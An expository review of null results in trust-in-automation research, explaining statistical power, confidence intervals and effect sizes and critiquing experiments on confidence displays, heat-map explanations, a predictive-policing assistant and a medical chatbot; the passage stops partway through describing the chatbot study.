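# Null results in research on trust in automation, and what they say about experimental design

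## Trust, explanation cues and what a null result is

Research on trust in automation, a subject in psychology and engineering, covers how people come to trust machines that sort information, give advice or control equipment for them, and what people then do with those machines. Examples include autopilots, alarms and software that reads medical images, and much recent work deals with artificial intelligence (AI).

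People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later researchers have adopted, gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

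A popular remedy is to show users something about how the machine reached its answer. Many researchers have tested whether this changes trust or behaviour, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should and ignore it when they should not. They found that the interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

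Findings of "no effect" usually rest on a null result, meaning a test that did not reach statistical significance. A null result may occur because the intervention has no effect or because the experiment had little chance of detecting its effect.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what people do: they follow the system's advice, reject it or leave the system to work alone. One measure of reliance is the compliance rate, the share of trials on which a person follows the system's advice.

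Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Many other factors, including workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill, can therefore affect whether trust leads to reliance.

People don't always rely on the automation they trust, or trust the automation they rely on. A driver may think a navigation app is excellent and still leave it off on the way to work because typing in the address is too much trouble. The same driver, lost at night in a foreign city, may follow every turn from an app that has already sent her down a closed road. She doesn't trust it much, but she has no alternative. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 experiment by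 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others, yet were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A trust score alone is not enough to judge calibration, because an average rating of 4 out of 5 is sensible for an aid that is nearly always right but too high for one that is right half the time.

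### Why a cue might raise trust, and why it might not

An explanation cue is any information shown to users about how a system reached its output or how certain that output is. Examples are written reasons, highlighted regions of an image, and confidence scores such as "87% sure". A better algorithm is not an explanation cue, because it changes the system, not what users know about it.

The case for cues starts from the fact that few users can fully understand a complex machine. Lee and See argued that trust fills that gap, and that it draws on what people know of the machine's purpose, process and past performance. A display can convey all three, so they advised designers to show the system's intermediate results in a form operators can follow. They also collected findings in which presentation alone seemed to affect trust. For instance, more realistic imagery raised trust in an aid that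 pointed out targets.

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed a model in 2015 that sorts the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust technology, and it varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust shifts with mood, workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes first from the system's reputation and the user's experience with similar systems, and then from using the system itself. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) applied the model to confidence displays in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*. They predicted that confidence information would raise overall trust, because a more transparent interface helps users understand what the system is doing and so should improve learned trust. In the same model, though, the system's performance is the main influence on trust during use. A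 cue therefore has to add to what users can already see, which is a reason to expect a modest effect.

The third theory comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided the information that an operator might need about an autonomous agent into three levels:

1. the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions
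2. the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them
3. the outcomes that the agent projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty

For a robotic vehicle, the three levels might be the route it proposes, the reason it avoided a bridge, and the chance that it arrives on time. Explanation cues belong mostly to the second and third. More information means more to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise unless the display was well designed.

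Although experimenters have often cited this model when predicting that a cue would raise trust, Chen and colleagues wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If an operator learns from the display that the system is unreliable, trust should fall. Lee and See had given much the same advice ten years earlier: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

The expectation that cues raise trust thus goes further than the theories behind it support. It is called the explainability-trust hypothesis, and Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, found it, stated or unstated, in a great many studies. They object that the hypothesis only covers explanations that help a user recognise a correct output. An explanation can also expose a wrong output, for example by revealing that the system relied on an irrelevant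 detail.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that operators performed better with more transparent agents and perceived them as more trustworthy. That fits the 2014 caution if the trust was warranted, but transparency may instead have raised trust regardless of whether it was warranted. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied too much on the AI as a result.

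It is therefore hard to predict how a cue will affect average trust. Suppose an aid is right in half of its cases, and a good cue lets people tell which half. Trust might rise by half a point in the correct cases and fall by half a point in the wrong ones. The average would stay the same, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would report a null result even though the cue had worked as intended.

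### The usual experiment

Researchers build or simulate an aid, recruit volunteers and randomly assign half to a version with the cue and half to a version without it. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, apart from the cue. In each of a series of trials, participants see a case, such as a photograph or a medical scan, along with the aid's recommendation, and make a decision. Afterwards they fill in a trust questionnaire, and the researchers compare the two groups' average scores.

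In a common variant, each person uses every version. Ingram and colleagues had 74 participants judge 160 images with the help of a classifier, software that labels what a picture contains. Each participant used a plain interface and three that showed the classifier's confidence as a bar graph, a percentage or a coloured icon. This design compares people with themselves, so stable differences between people add less noise to the result.

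A trust questionnaire is a list of statements that participants rate, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes one such questionnaire, in which the researchers reverse the scores on negative statements so that a higher number always means more trust.

Reliance needs other measures, such as the compliance rate or, for numerical estimates, the "weight of advice". If a participant first guesses 100, sees the aid's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, they have moved half of the way to the aid's estimate, so the weight is 0.5.

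Researchers have not always distinguished between behavioural and attitudinal measures of trust. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan reported that certain explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found that their explanation interface did not affect it. The two results need not contradict each other, because the first concerns behaviour and the second an attitude.

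### Reading a non-significant result

In a hypothetical experiment, 20 people see a confidence display and 20 do not, and all of them rate their trust from 1 to 5. The average rating is 3.7 in the display group and 3.4 in the other. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the ratings, is 0.75 within each group.

The effect size, or how large the difference is, is usually measured here with Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. That is plausible for this field. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.4 when comparing two groups of equal size. This is only a rough guide, because the results varied widely between studies and a correlation does not show that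 the explanations caused the trust.

Two groups of 20 would rarely have identical averages even if the display did nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect and every other assumption behind the test were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the second condition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Calculating the p-value requires the standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference would vary from one repetition of the experiment to the next. Here it is 0.75 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.24. The observed difference is 1.26 times the standard error, which gives p = 0.21. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this is a null result.

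The 95% confidence interval, which runs from −0.18 to 0.78, is more informative. It contains every value for the true difference that the same kind of test would not reject at the 0.05 level. When its assumptions are met, the method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. This interval includes both zero and a rise of three quarters of a point, which would be a very large effect.

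Statistical power is the probability that a study reaches significance if an effect of a stated size exists. If the display raises trust by 0.3 points, an experiment with 20 people per group would detect the effect only about 23% of the time and produce a null result otherwise. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which takes far more participants. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one of two studies of the same real effect will reach significance.

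The table sets the example beside two larger experiments, also invented, with the same spread of ratings.

| People per group | Difference in mean trust | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 | 0.79 |

The first two experiments found exactly the same difference, so they do not conflict, even though one result is null and the other is highly significant. The small experiment and the one with a difference of 0.02 both produced null results, but they justify different conclusions. After the small one, a researcher may write "we found no significant difference" and very little else. To claim that the difference is small, the researcher needs an interval that excludes large differences. The interval from −0.13 to 0.17 does so, provided that 0.17 points is too little to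 matter. The claim that there is no difference is stronger still, because it means a difference of exactly zero. No ordinary confidence interval can establish that, because the interval always has some width. Equivalence tests and Bayes factors are more formal ways to argue that an effect is negligible or absent.

Psychologists often treat a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles made this error, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Their coding was strict, since even "the groups were similar" counted as an error. When they counted only explicit claims about the wider population,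 the estimate was still 54% to 62%. Training does not seem to solve the problem. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results, and found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including teachers.

### How an experiment can miss a real effect

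A small sample is the most familiar explanation for a null result, and the first thing to check is whether the study had enough participants to detect an effect large enough to matter. But a large sample cannot fix every flaw in a study's design.

Trust matters when people depend on the system and the outcome is uncertain, so a suitable task needs both conditions. If participants can see the right answer for themselves, or lose nothing by being wrong, they have little need for the aid and even less for an explanation of it.

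A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed or understood what the experimenter varied, such as an explanation cue. When some participants miss the cue, the average effect shrinks in proportion to their share of the group. If a cue raises trust by 0.4 points among those who read it and half of the group never look, the group average rises by only 0.2 points.

The cue's effect may also differ from person to person. A cue that reassures novices and worries experts can leave average trust unchanged. The cue's average effect is called a main effect, and a difference in its effect between groups or conditions is called an interaction. A null main effect is compatible with a large interaction, but researchers have to test for the interaction and usually need more participants to detect it.

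The test cases need the same scrutiny as the participants, because they are also a sample. If every image is easy, or the aid makes only one kind of mistake, the experiment covers few of the situations in which the cue might help. If there are only a few cases, the result may depend more on which cases were used than on the cue.

The last question is whether the measure was sensitive enough. A questionnaire cannot show much of a rise if people without the cue already average 4.8 out of 5, and a single rating at the end may hide changes from trial to trial. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, cite a literature survey which found that researchers had made up most of the trust questionnaires in use for their own studies and never validated them. Even two validated scales, one for automation in general and one for robots, turned out to capture different perceptions.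 Hopko and Mehta add that asking participants about trust can prompt them to think about it, which may disturb the effect that the experimenter wants to measure.

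## An image classifier whose confidence displays did not raise trust

In the image-classifier experiment by Ingram and colleagues, 74 participants gave nearly 12,000 trust ratings. They noticed and liked the confidence displays, but their trust did not rise significantly. It is less clear whether the task gave the displays enough opportunity to affect trust, and whether the trust rating was sensitive enough to detect a change.

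### The experiment

The classifier was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Most participants were students at the University of Glasgow. The researchers chose 160 photographs of ordinary things, such as food, vehicles, animals and household objects, so that AlexNet labelled exactly half of them correctly. They also cropped and blurred half the images, so that right and wrong labels appeared equally often on clear and unclear pictures.

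Participants worked through four blocks of 40 images, one with the plain interface and one with each confidence display. The colour display turned the label red when confidence was below 33%, green when it was above 66% and yellow in between. The bar graph showed the five most probable labels. The researchers explained each display before the block that used it.

For every image, participants first rated how familiar its contents were. Then they saw the classifier's label and rated how accurately it described the image and how much they trusted the classifier. Finally, they kept the label or replaced it with their own. They made all the ratings on sliders from 0 to 100.

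| Interface | Mean trust | Labels accepted | Seconds per image | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Colour | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the interfaces (F(3,219) = 1.66, p = .18). The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with those that chance alone would produce, and it averages about 1 when there is no effect. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, was .02 for the interface and .76 for the correctness of the label. Average trust was 72 when AlexNet labelled a clear picture correctly and 24 when it labelled one incorrectly.

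People noticed the displays. They spent almost three seconds longer on each image with the bar graph than with the plain interface, and only 7% picked the plain interface for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 more images. The timing evidence is weaker for the other two displays, though a coloured word takes hardly any time to read. The researchers did not test whether people understood the scores.

Ingram and colleagues found no interaction between interface and label correctness, in either trust or compliance. This is evidence against the possibility that opposite effects on right and wrong labels cancelled out in the average, although they did not publish the size of the interaction and a small one remains possible. The compliance rate differed slightly between interfaces overall (p < .05), but no two interfaces differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the plain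 interface's rate fell in the middle.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

In the published figures, trust averaged 1.4 points higher with a display than without one. If Ingram and colleagues had run an ordinary analysis of variance on the ratings, an F of 1.66 would imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for that difference and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 3.4. They used a rank-based method instead, because the ratings were not normally distributed, so the standard error and interval are approximate. Still, they suggest that the displays, taken together, raised the ratings by no more than three or four points out of 100.

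The percentage display did best, at 2.7 points above the plain interface. The same rough method gives an interval from 0.2 to 5.3 for that comparison alone, which just excludes zero. But choosing the best of three displays after seeing the results makes the interval look more convincing than it is.

In a later doctoral thesis, *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) put the experiment's power at .835 and estimated that a power of .95 would have needed about 108 participants. These figures use the effect size the experiment itself found, so they add little to the p-value. They also look optimistic, since the published F statistic implies an observed power nearer to .4. The confidence interval is more useful, and it suggests that sample size is not the main problem. If the displays can raise trust by ten points, something about the task or the measure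 prevented them from doing so.

### Easy pictures, no stakes and unfamiliar formats

Ingram and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people could label the pictures themselves. This is plausible for the clear pictures. Participants rated their familiarity with the contents at more than 92 out of 100, and accepted 87% of the correct labels but only 7% of the wrong ones.

The blurred pictures were much harder. Familiarity fell to 41 for images AlexNet labeled correctly and 30 for those it got wrong, and participants accepted 31% of the wrong labels. The researchers had predicted that the displays would help most with these images. They found no interaction between interface and image clarity, so an easy task can't be the whole explanation for the null result.

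The published procedure has no step in which participants learned the correct answer, which may matter more. They could see whether a green label was justified when the picture was clear, but they needed the colour only when the picture was too blurred for them to check it. To learn how reliable the scores were, they would have had to study them on the clear images and apply what they learned to the blurred ones, within a block of 40.

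Participants also lost nothing by accepting wrong labels, because they earned £6 an hour either way. Ingram and colleagues list this as a limitation, but note that participants still trusted the classifier less when it was wrong and usually rejected its errors, which suggests that they took the task seriously. This is fair evidence of effort, but people can work hard at a task without depending on the aid. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, draw on earlier work to argue that trust requires some risk of loss. Someone with little at stake may feel confident in a classifier without trusting it with an important decision.

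Freel and colleagues compared high and low stakes by asking 364 online participants to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw 14 images, on which the classifier made one false alarm or none. The role had no significant main effect on trust, but the seriousness of the error did. Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the severe-error conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. Some individual comparisons were significant only in the military role, but the overall analysis did not show that the two roles differed. Participants had nothing to lose themselves, so the results are better evidence about imagined stakes than about real ones.

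Ingram and colleagues also wonder whether the displays were hard to read, and they cite evidence that people misinterpret bar graphs. This explanation fits the colour display less well, because reading a colour requires no skill with graphs or numbers. But a yellow label could mean anything from a one-in-three to a two-in-three chance, so a participant could easily recognise the colour without knowing whether to keep the label.

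### What the trust slider measured

The researchers told participants to rate accuracy for the current image only, but to base their trust rating on their continuing experience with the classifier. The procedure made these judgements hard to separate. Participants rated accuracy and then immediately rated trust on an identical slider. Both sliders reset to 50 before the next image, so participants had to reconstruct their overall level of trust 160 times.

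The results suggest that participants often rated the classifier's latest answer rather than its record so far. Right and wrong labels came in random order, so a participant's earlier experience was, on average, almost the same before a right label as before a wrong one. Someone who reported the running percentage of correct answers would have given ratings only about 3 points higher after right labels than after wrong ones, but the actual gap was 32 points.

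The trust ratings also look very much like the accuracy ratings:

| Label and image | Mean accuracy rating | Mean trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 92 | 72 |
| Right, blurred | 59 | 51 |
| Wrong, blurred | 34 | 36 |
| Wrong, clear | 10 | 24 |

The four pairs lie almost on a straight line, as if participants had judged whether the label was right and then given a rating somewhat closer to the middle of the scale. If so, a confidence display could have had little effect on the rating, because someone who sees a photograph of a dog labelled "teapot" will give a low score whatever the colour of the label.

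Following the instructions exactly would have caused a different problem. Participants knew that every block used the same classifier, so if they were rating their experience with it across the whole experiment, they had little reason to change their answer when the interface changed. The researchers could have avoided both problems by asking a few questions about trust at the end of each block, referring only to the interface just used. They already gave participants a workload questionnaire at that point.

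The slider can still be useful. Recent events can reasonably weigh more than old ones in a person's trust, and Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust when a severe error came last. But a recency effect is a problem in a rating meant to sum up a system, particularly when the researchers want to detect a small difference between interfaces.

### A second experiment, with heat maps

The remaining explanation was low reliability: a classifier that is wrong half of the time may make such a poor impression that no display can improve it. Ingram tested this in the thesis with a different network, SqueezeNet, and without the deliberate blurring. SqueezeNet classified 90% of the images correctly in half of the blocks and 60% in the others.

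The experiment also introduced an explanation cue called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which lays a heat map over the photograph, with warmer colours on the areas that contributed most to the label. If the network labels a picture "dog" and the warm colours cover a sofa, the user has reason to doubt the label. Each of the 49 participants judged 240 images and used four interfaces at both levels of reliability. One interface was plain, one showed confidence scores, one showed the heat map and one showed both cues.

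Even at higher reliability, the interface again had no significant effect on trust. Mean trust ranged from 63.5 to 65.4 across the interfaces (F(3,144) = 1.04, p = .38, partial eta squared = .02). Reliability itself had a much larger effect (partial eta squared = .60).

The pattern was, if anything, the opposite of what the low-reliability explanation predicts. Trust was four to six points higher with both cues than with neither in the 60% blocks, but about a point lower in the 90% blocks, an interaction that narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Ingram suggested that trust in the 90% blocks was already too high to rise further, or that users of such a reliable classifier did not need the extra information. The first suggestion is doubtful as a general explanation, because average trust in those blocks was around 74 out of 100. Blaming one null result on low reliability and the next on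 high reliability is also risky, because together the two explanations can fit almost any result unless researchers say beforehand at what level of reliability they expect a cue to work.

Ingram had wanted as many participants as in the first experiment, but the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment. The smaller sample could have hidden a modest effect on trust. It was still large enough to reveal an effect on participants' understanding of why the classifier had made its decision, which they rated on another slider. The average rating rose from 68.7 with the plain interface to 71.8 with the heat map (p < .01). The gain was largest when the classifier was wrong. In the 90% blocks, ratings of understanding for its errors rose from 36 to 45.

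Participants rated their own understanding, and Ingram notes that they may not have known what the classifier was doing. Still, the finding is consistent with the null result for trust, because seeing why a machine made a mistake can make the mistake easier to understand without giving anyone a reason to trust the machine more.

The second experiment also partly answers the criticism of the trust slider. After an error, average trust was 57 in the 90% blocks but only 43 in the 60% blocks, so participants were responding to the classifier's record as well as to its latest answer. In the first experiment the record was the same in every block, so only the displays could have changed the part of the rating that didn't depend on the latest answer.

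Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The heat map alone was the only version that significantly improved understanding, but just 8% of participants preferred it, half as many as preferred the plain interface. The interface with both cues was the favourite of 45%. The popularity of the confidence displays in the first experiment may therefore show only that people liked them.

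### The quality of the confidence score

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, blame the score itself. A classifier such as AlexNet gives each possible label a probability and picks the label with the highest one. Ingram and colleagues displayed these probabilities as the classifier's confidence. Warmsley and colleagues argue that these probabilities are a poor measure of whether the label is correct, because ordinary training does not force them to match how often the labels are right. A classifier can give a 95% probability to labels that are wrong much more than 5% of the time.

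A score is calibrated when the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) gives the example of a weather model, where it should rain on about 80% of the days that are given an 80% chance of rain. But a calibrated score can still be uninformative. AlexNet was right half of the time, and its average confidence was between 49.5% and 53.6% in each of the four image sets, so its confidence was about right on average. A display that read "50%" for every image would have been just as accurate on average, but it would not have helped users decide which labels to accept, because that requires high scores on correct labels and low scores on wrong ones.

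Ingram and colleagues did not report how well AlexNet's scores separated right labels from wrong ones. Warmsley and colleagues found that the scores for right and wrong labels overlapped substantially, but they used their own classifier and a different collection of images. Their explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it applies to the 160 photographs in the original experiment.

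They tested it with two versions of a classifier, each right 80% of the time. The first used the ordinary probability as its confidence, and the second used an additional network trained to estimate whether the label was correct. For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Needless interventions and uncorrected errors both lowered a team score. After each image, participants saw the label with its confidence and rated their trust.

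Participants reported 34% more trust in the version with the better estimate in the first round of the experiment, a very large effect (d = 1.93), and 52% more in the second. With the better estimate, they also took over unnecessarily about 4 times per session instead of 9 and let fewer errors through.

However, this experiment changed too much at once to show why the earlier displays failed. The confidence estimate also determined when the machine asked for help. A machine that asks at the wrong moments wastes its user's time and points, and people might trust it less for that reason even without seeing a confidence score. Both versions displayed confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a good display is better than none.

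The trust rating also differed. The two versions were named Wall-E and R2D2, and participants could see their previous and average ratings. Because the versions seemed to be separate machines, it was easier to report different levels of trust than when one machine appears with four interfaces. Each round had only eight participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. All of them were engineers or scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked, and the researchers have a patent application pending for the laboratory's technology.

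A larger experiment gives better evidence that the quality of the score matters. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) had 130 online participants check a classifier's labels. One group used a model whose confidence roughly matched its accuracy, and the other used a model whose confidence was high whether its labels were right or wrong. The first group performed better and became more willing to rely on the model over time.

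Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, analysed what the same participants wrote about the experience. Those with the calibrated model mentioned trust more often and distrust less often, and they more often described using the confidence colours to decide which images to check. The researchers flagged any difference of more than 30% in how often a theme came up, without a significance test, so the written answers can suggest how people used the colours but are weaker evidence of an effect on trust. Here too, every group had a confidence display, so the comparison can't show whether the calibrated display helped or the overconfident one did harm.

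### What a realistic task requires

It is tempting to conclude that the Glasgow experiments were too artificial. The studies do differ in ways that could affect how much people needed the classifier and its confidence score:

| Study | Correct labels | Cost of an error | Time limit | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingram and colleagues | 50% | None | None reported | No significant effect of confidence displays |
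| Ingram | 60% or 90% | None | None reported | No significant effect of confidence or heat map |
| Warmsley and colleagues | 80% | Lower team score | 5 seconds to decide | Higher with the better confidence estimate |
| Meyers and colleagues | About 80% | 25 cents | 15 seconds for 15 images | More mentions of trust with calibrated confidence |

The table can't show that realism made the difference, because the last two studies compared a good score with a bad one, while the first two compared a score with none. It does help show what "realism" might mean. The photographs in the study by Meyers and colleagues, which showed cats and dogs, were no more realistic than those in Glasgow. But participants had only about a second per image, started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every mistake. One of them described "burning through my bonus" before deciding to focus on the images with yellow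 borders, which marked low confidence. The display was worth using because the speed made an otherwise trivial task demanding.

A participant who doesn't care about the answer therefore won't depend on the aid even when the task is difficult, while one who lacks the time to do the task alone can depend on it heavily even when the task is easy. The Glasgow participants took about 17 seconds over each image, and presumably spent much of that on the sliders. A police officer sorting thousands of seized photographs, one of the uses that Ingram and colleagues had in mind, would never work like that. The officer would want to know which labels were safe to leave unchecked, and could use a confidence score to decide.

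A simulated classifier's reliability should also be plausible. People are unlikely to keep using a classifier that is wrong half the time, and they may stop paying attention to its confidence once they see how often it fails. Freel and colleagues chose 92% accuracy for theirs partly because good systems typically score between 80% and 90% on standard tests.

One good argument against making experiments more realistic is that reliable systems rarely make errors, and researchers need errors to study how trust responds to them. Each participant in the first Glasgow experiment saw 80 wrong labels in about 45 minutes. At 92% accuracy, a participant would need to see 1,000 images to encounter as many, which would take nearly five hours at the same pace. Freel and colleagues had to rely on a single error per person.

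Realistic settings also add noise. Police officers and radiologists are harder to recruit than students, and they differ in experience, habits and opinions of earlier software. Time pressure and interruptions also vary from day to day. These differences widen the spread of the results, so a realistic experiment with 30 professionals could easily miss an effect that an artificial one with 74 students would find. Real stakes raise ethical problems too, since researchers should not let a patient go undiagnosed to test whether a bar graph improves trust. A simple task makes it easier to identify a cause. Because Ingram and colleagues kept the classifier the same and assigned the image sets to the interfaces at random, they could have attributed a difference in trust to the display with some confidence.

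But many of these costs come from reproducing a workplace, which a trust experiment may not need to do. The military role in the study by Freel and colleagues added the appearance of high stakes and had no detectable effect on average trust. A bonus and a countdown are cheap, and they give participants a real reason to rely on the aid. Researchers can also check whether participants have that reason by having them do part of the task alone. If they are just as fast and accurate without the classifier, its confidence score is of little use to them, and researchers should expect a null result for trust.

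## Predictive policing and symptom checkers: how many participants a trust study needs

The first Glasgow experiment had enough data to show that a large rise in the trust ratings was unlikely. Many studies of explanations can't rule out nearly as much, often because of the effect size researchers choose to be able to detect before they recruit participants.

Two experiments planned for different effect sizes. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations in a simulated police system. They planned for a medium effect and analysed 180 lay participants. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested explanations from a medical chatbot. They planned for a small effect and analysed 750. The type of explanation did not significantly change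 lay participants' trust in either experiment.

### From an effect size to a number of people

Suppose researchers compare average trust in two groups of n people each. The standard error of the difference, in units of the standard deviation, is √(2/n). The observed difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero.

A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because chance pushes the observed difference below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So d must equal 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

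n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 63 people per group, d = 0.4 takes 98, and d = 0.2 takes 392. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. Exact calculations add one or two people per group. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) gives 64 per group for d = 0.5, and *Power to Detect What?* (Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) gives 787 in total for d = 0.2.

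The table shows the chance of a significant result for several group sizes and true effects.

| People per group | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 23% | 34% |
| 45 | 16% | 47% | 65% |
| 52 | 17% | 52% | 71% |
| 94 | 28% | 78% | 93% |
| 200 | 51% | 98% | over 99% |
| 392 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 52 people per group, a study has only about an even chance of detecting d = 0.4, which is roughly the average effect in the pooled research on explanations and trust. A null result from such a study is weak evidence against an effect of that size.

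The 80% target is a convention. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who judged that a false positive was about four times as bad for science as a missed effect. He could therefore accept a 20% risk of missing an effect when the risk of a false positive was 5%.

### Choosing where to send a patrol

Mehrotra and colleagues asked participants to choose which of several crime hotspots on a map the police should patrol. Participants read investigation notes, made a first choice, saw a simulated AI assistant's choice, and then gave a final answer. Correct answers earned ten points and wrong ones lost ten, with a bonus for the top three scores. After each of eight rounds, participants rated their trust from −100 to +100.

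One group saw only the assistant's choice. The other groups also saw an explanation as text, as a graphic or as both (a "hybrid"). The explanations included a confidence score, the main factors behind the choice and a similar past case. The assistant was right in four of the eight rounds, and participants did not learn their scores until the end.

Mehrotra and colleagues chose their sample size with G*Power, a popular program for power calculations. For comparisons of several groups, G*Power uses an effect size called f, the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. With two groups, f is half of d, so the program's default of f = 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.5. The calculation gave a minimum sample of 179 people. The researchers recruited 209 online, and 180 remained after attention checks, 45 per group.

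Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .479, partial eta squared below .01). Four measures of appropriate trust, such as following the assistant when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, also showed no significant difference. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the explanations "had no impact on any measures of appropriate trust".

If all three explanations raised trust equally, an f of 0.25 would require a rise of d = 0.58. If the real rise was d = 0.4, the overall test of four groups had only about a 45% chance of detecting it. Comparing the 45 people who saw no explanation with the 135 who saw one would have raised that chance to about 64% without adding participants, but it would not have shown which format worked best.

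The analysis also has the opposite problem of making chance differences more likely to look significant. The researchers found a significant difference in how useful people thought the explanations were, F(3,1436) = 4.35. The 1,436 degrees of freedom show that they treated the 1,440 ratings as independent, as though 1,440 people had given one rating each. But someone who finds an explanation useful in one round will probably find it useful in the next. If each person's ratings correlated with one another by more than about 0.1, a correct analysis would probably not find this difference significant. The published partial eta squared of .2 is also inconsistent with that F value, which implies about .01.

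If Mehrotra and colleagues analysed the trust ratings in the same way, their test made significance too easy to reach, and the result was still null. A correct test would almost certainly have given a larger p-value. That removes one reason to doubt the null result, but it doesn't make 45 people per group enough to detect a modest effect.

They also ran the experiment with 12 retired Dutch police officers, divided among the same four conditions. Officers who saw the hybrid explanation reported average trust of 61, against 41 for the others. Mehrotra and colleagues later describe this as a significant increase, but they report no test. If they divided the officers evenly, the hybrid average comes from three people. One officer in the no-explanation group had rated trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 before the experiment, when the average was 7.2. With groups this small, which group one sceptic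 was in could account for much of the difference.

The officers' comments are still useful. They knew the work, and half of them wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and looked at the assistant's recommendation afterwards. This may be part of the reason an explanation would matter little to an expert, but measuring how little it matters takes many more than 12 participants.

### A chatbot's diagnosis

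Woodcock and colleagues showed each participant a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning a patient and making a diagnosis. For half of the participants the diagnosis was migraine, and for the other half it was temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot then gave one of three explanations or none:

- the symptoms that most influenced the diagnosis
- the number of people with the same symptoms who had received that diagnosis
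- a counterfactual, such as "If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache"

Participants then answered 12 questions about matters such as their faith in the system and their understanding of the explanation.

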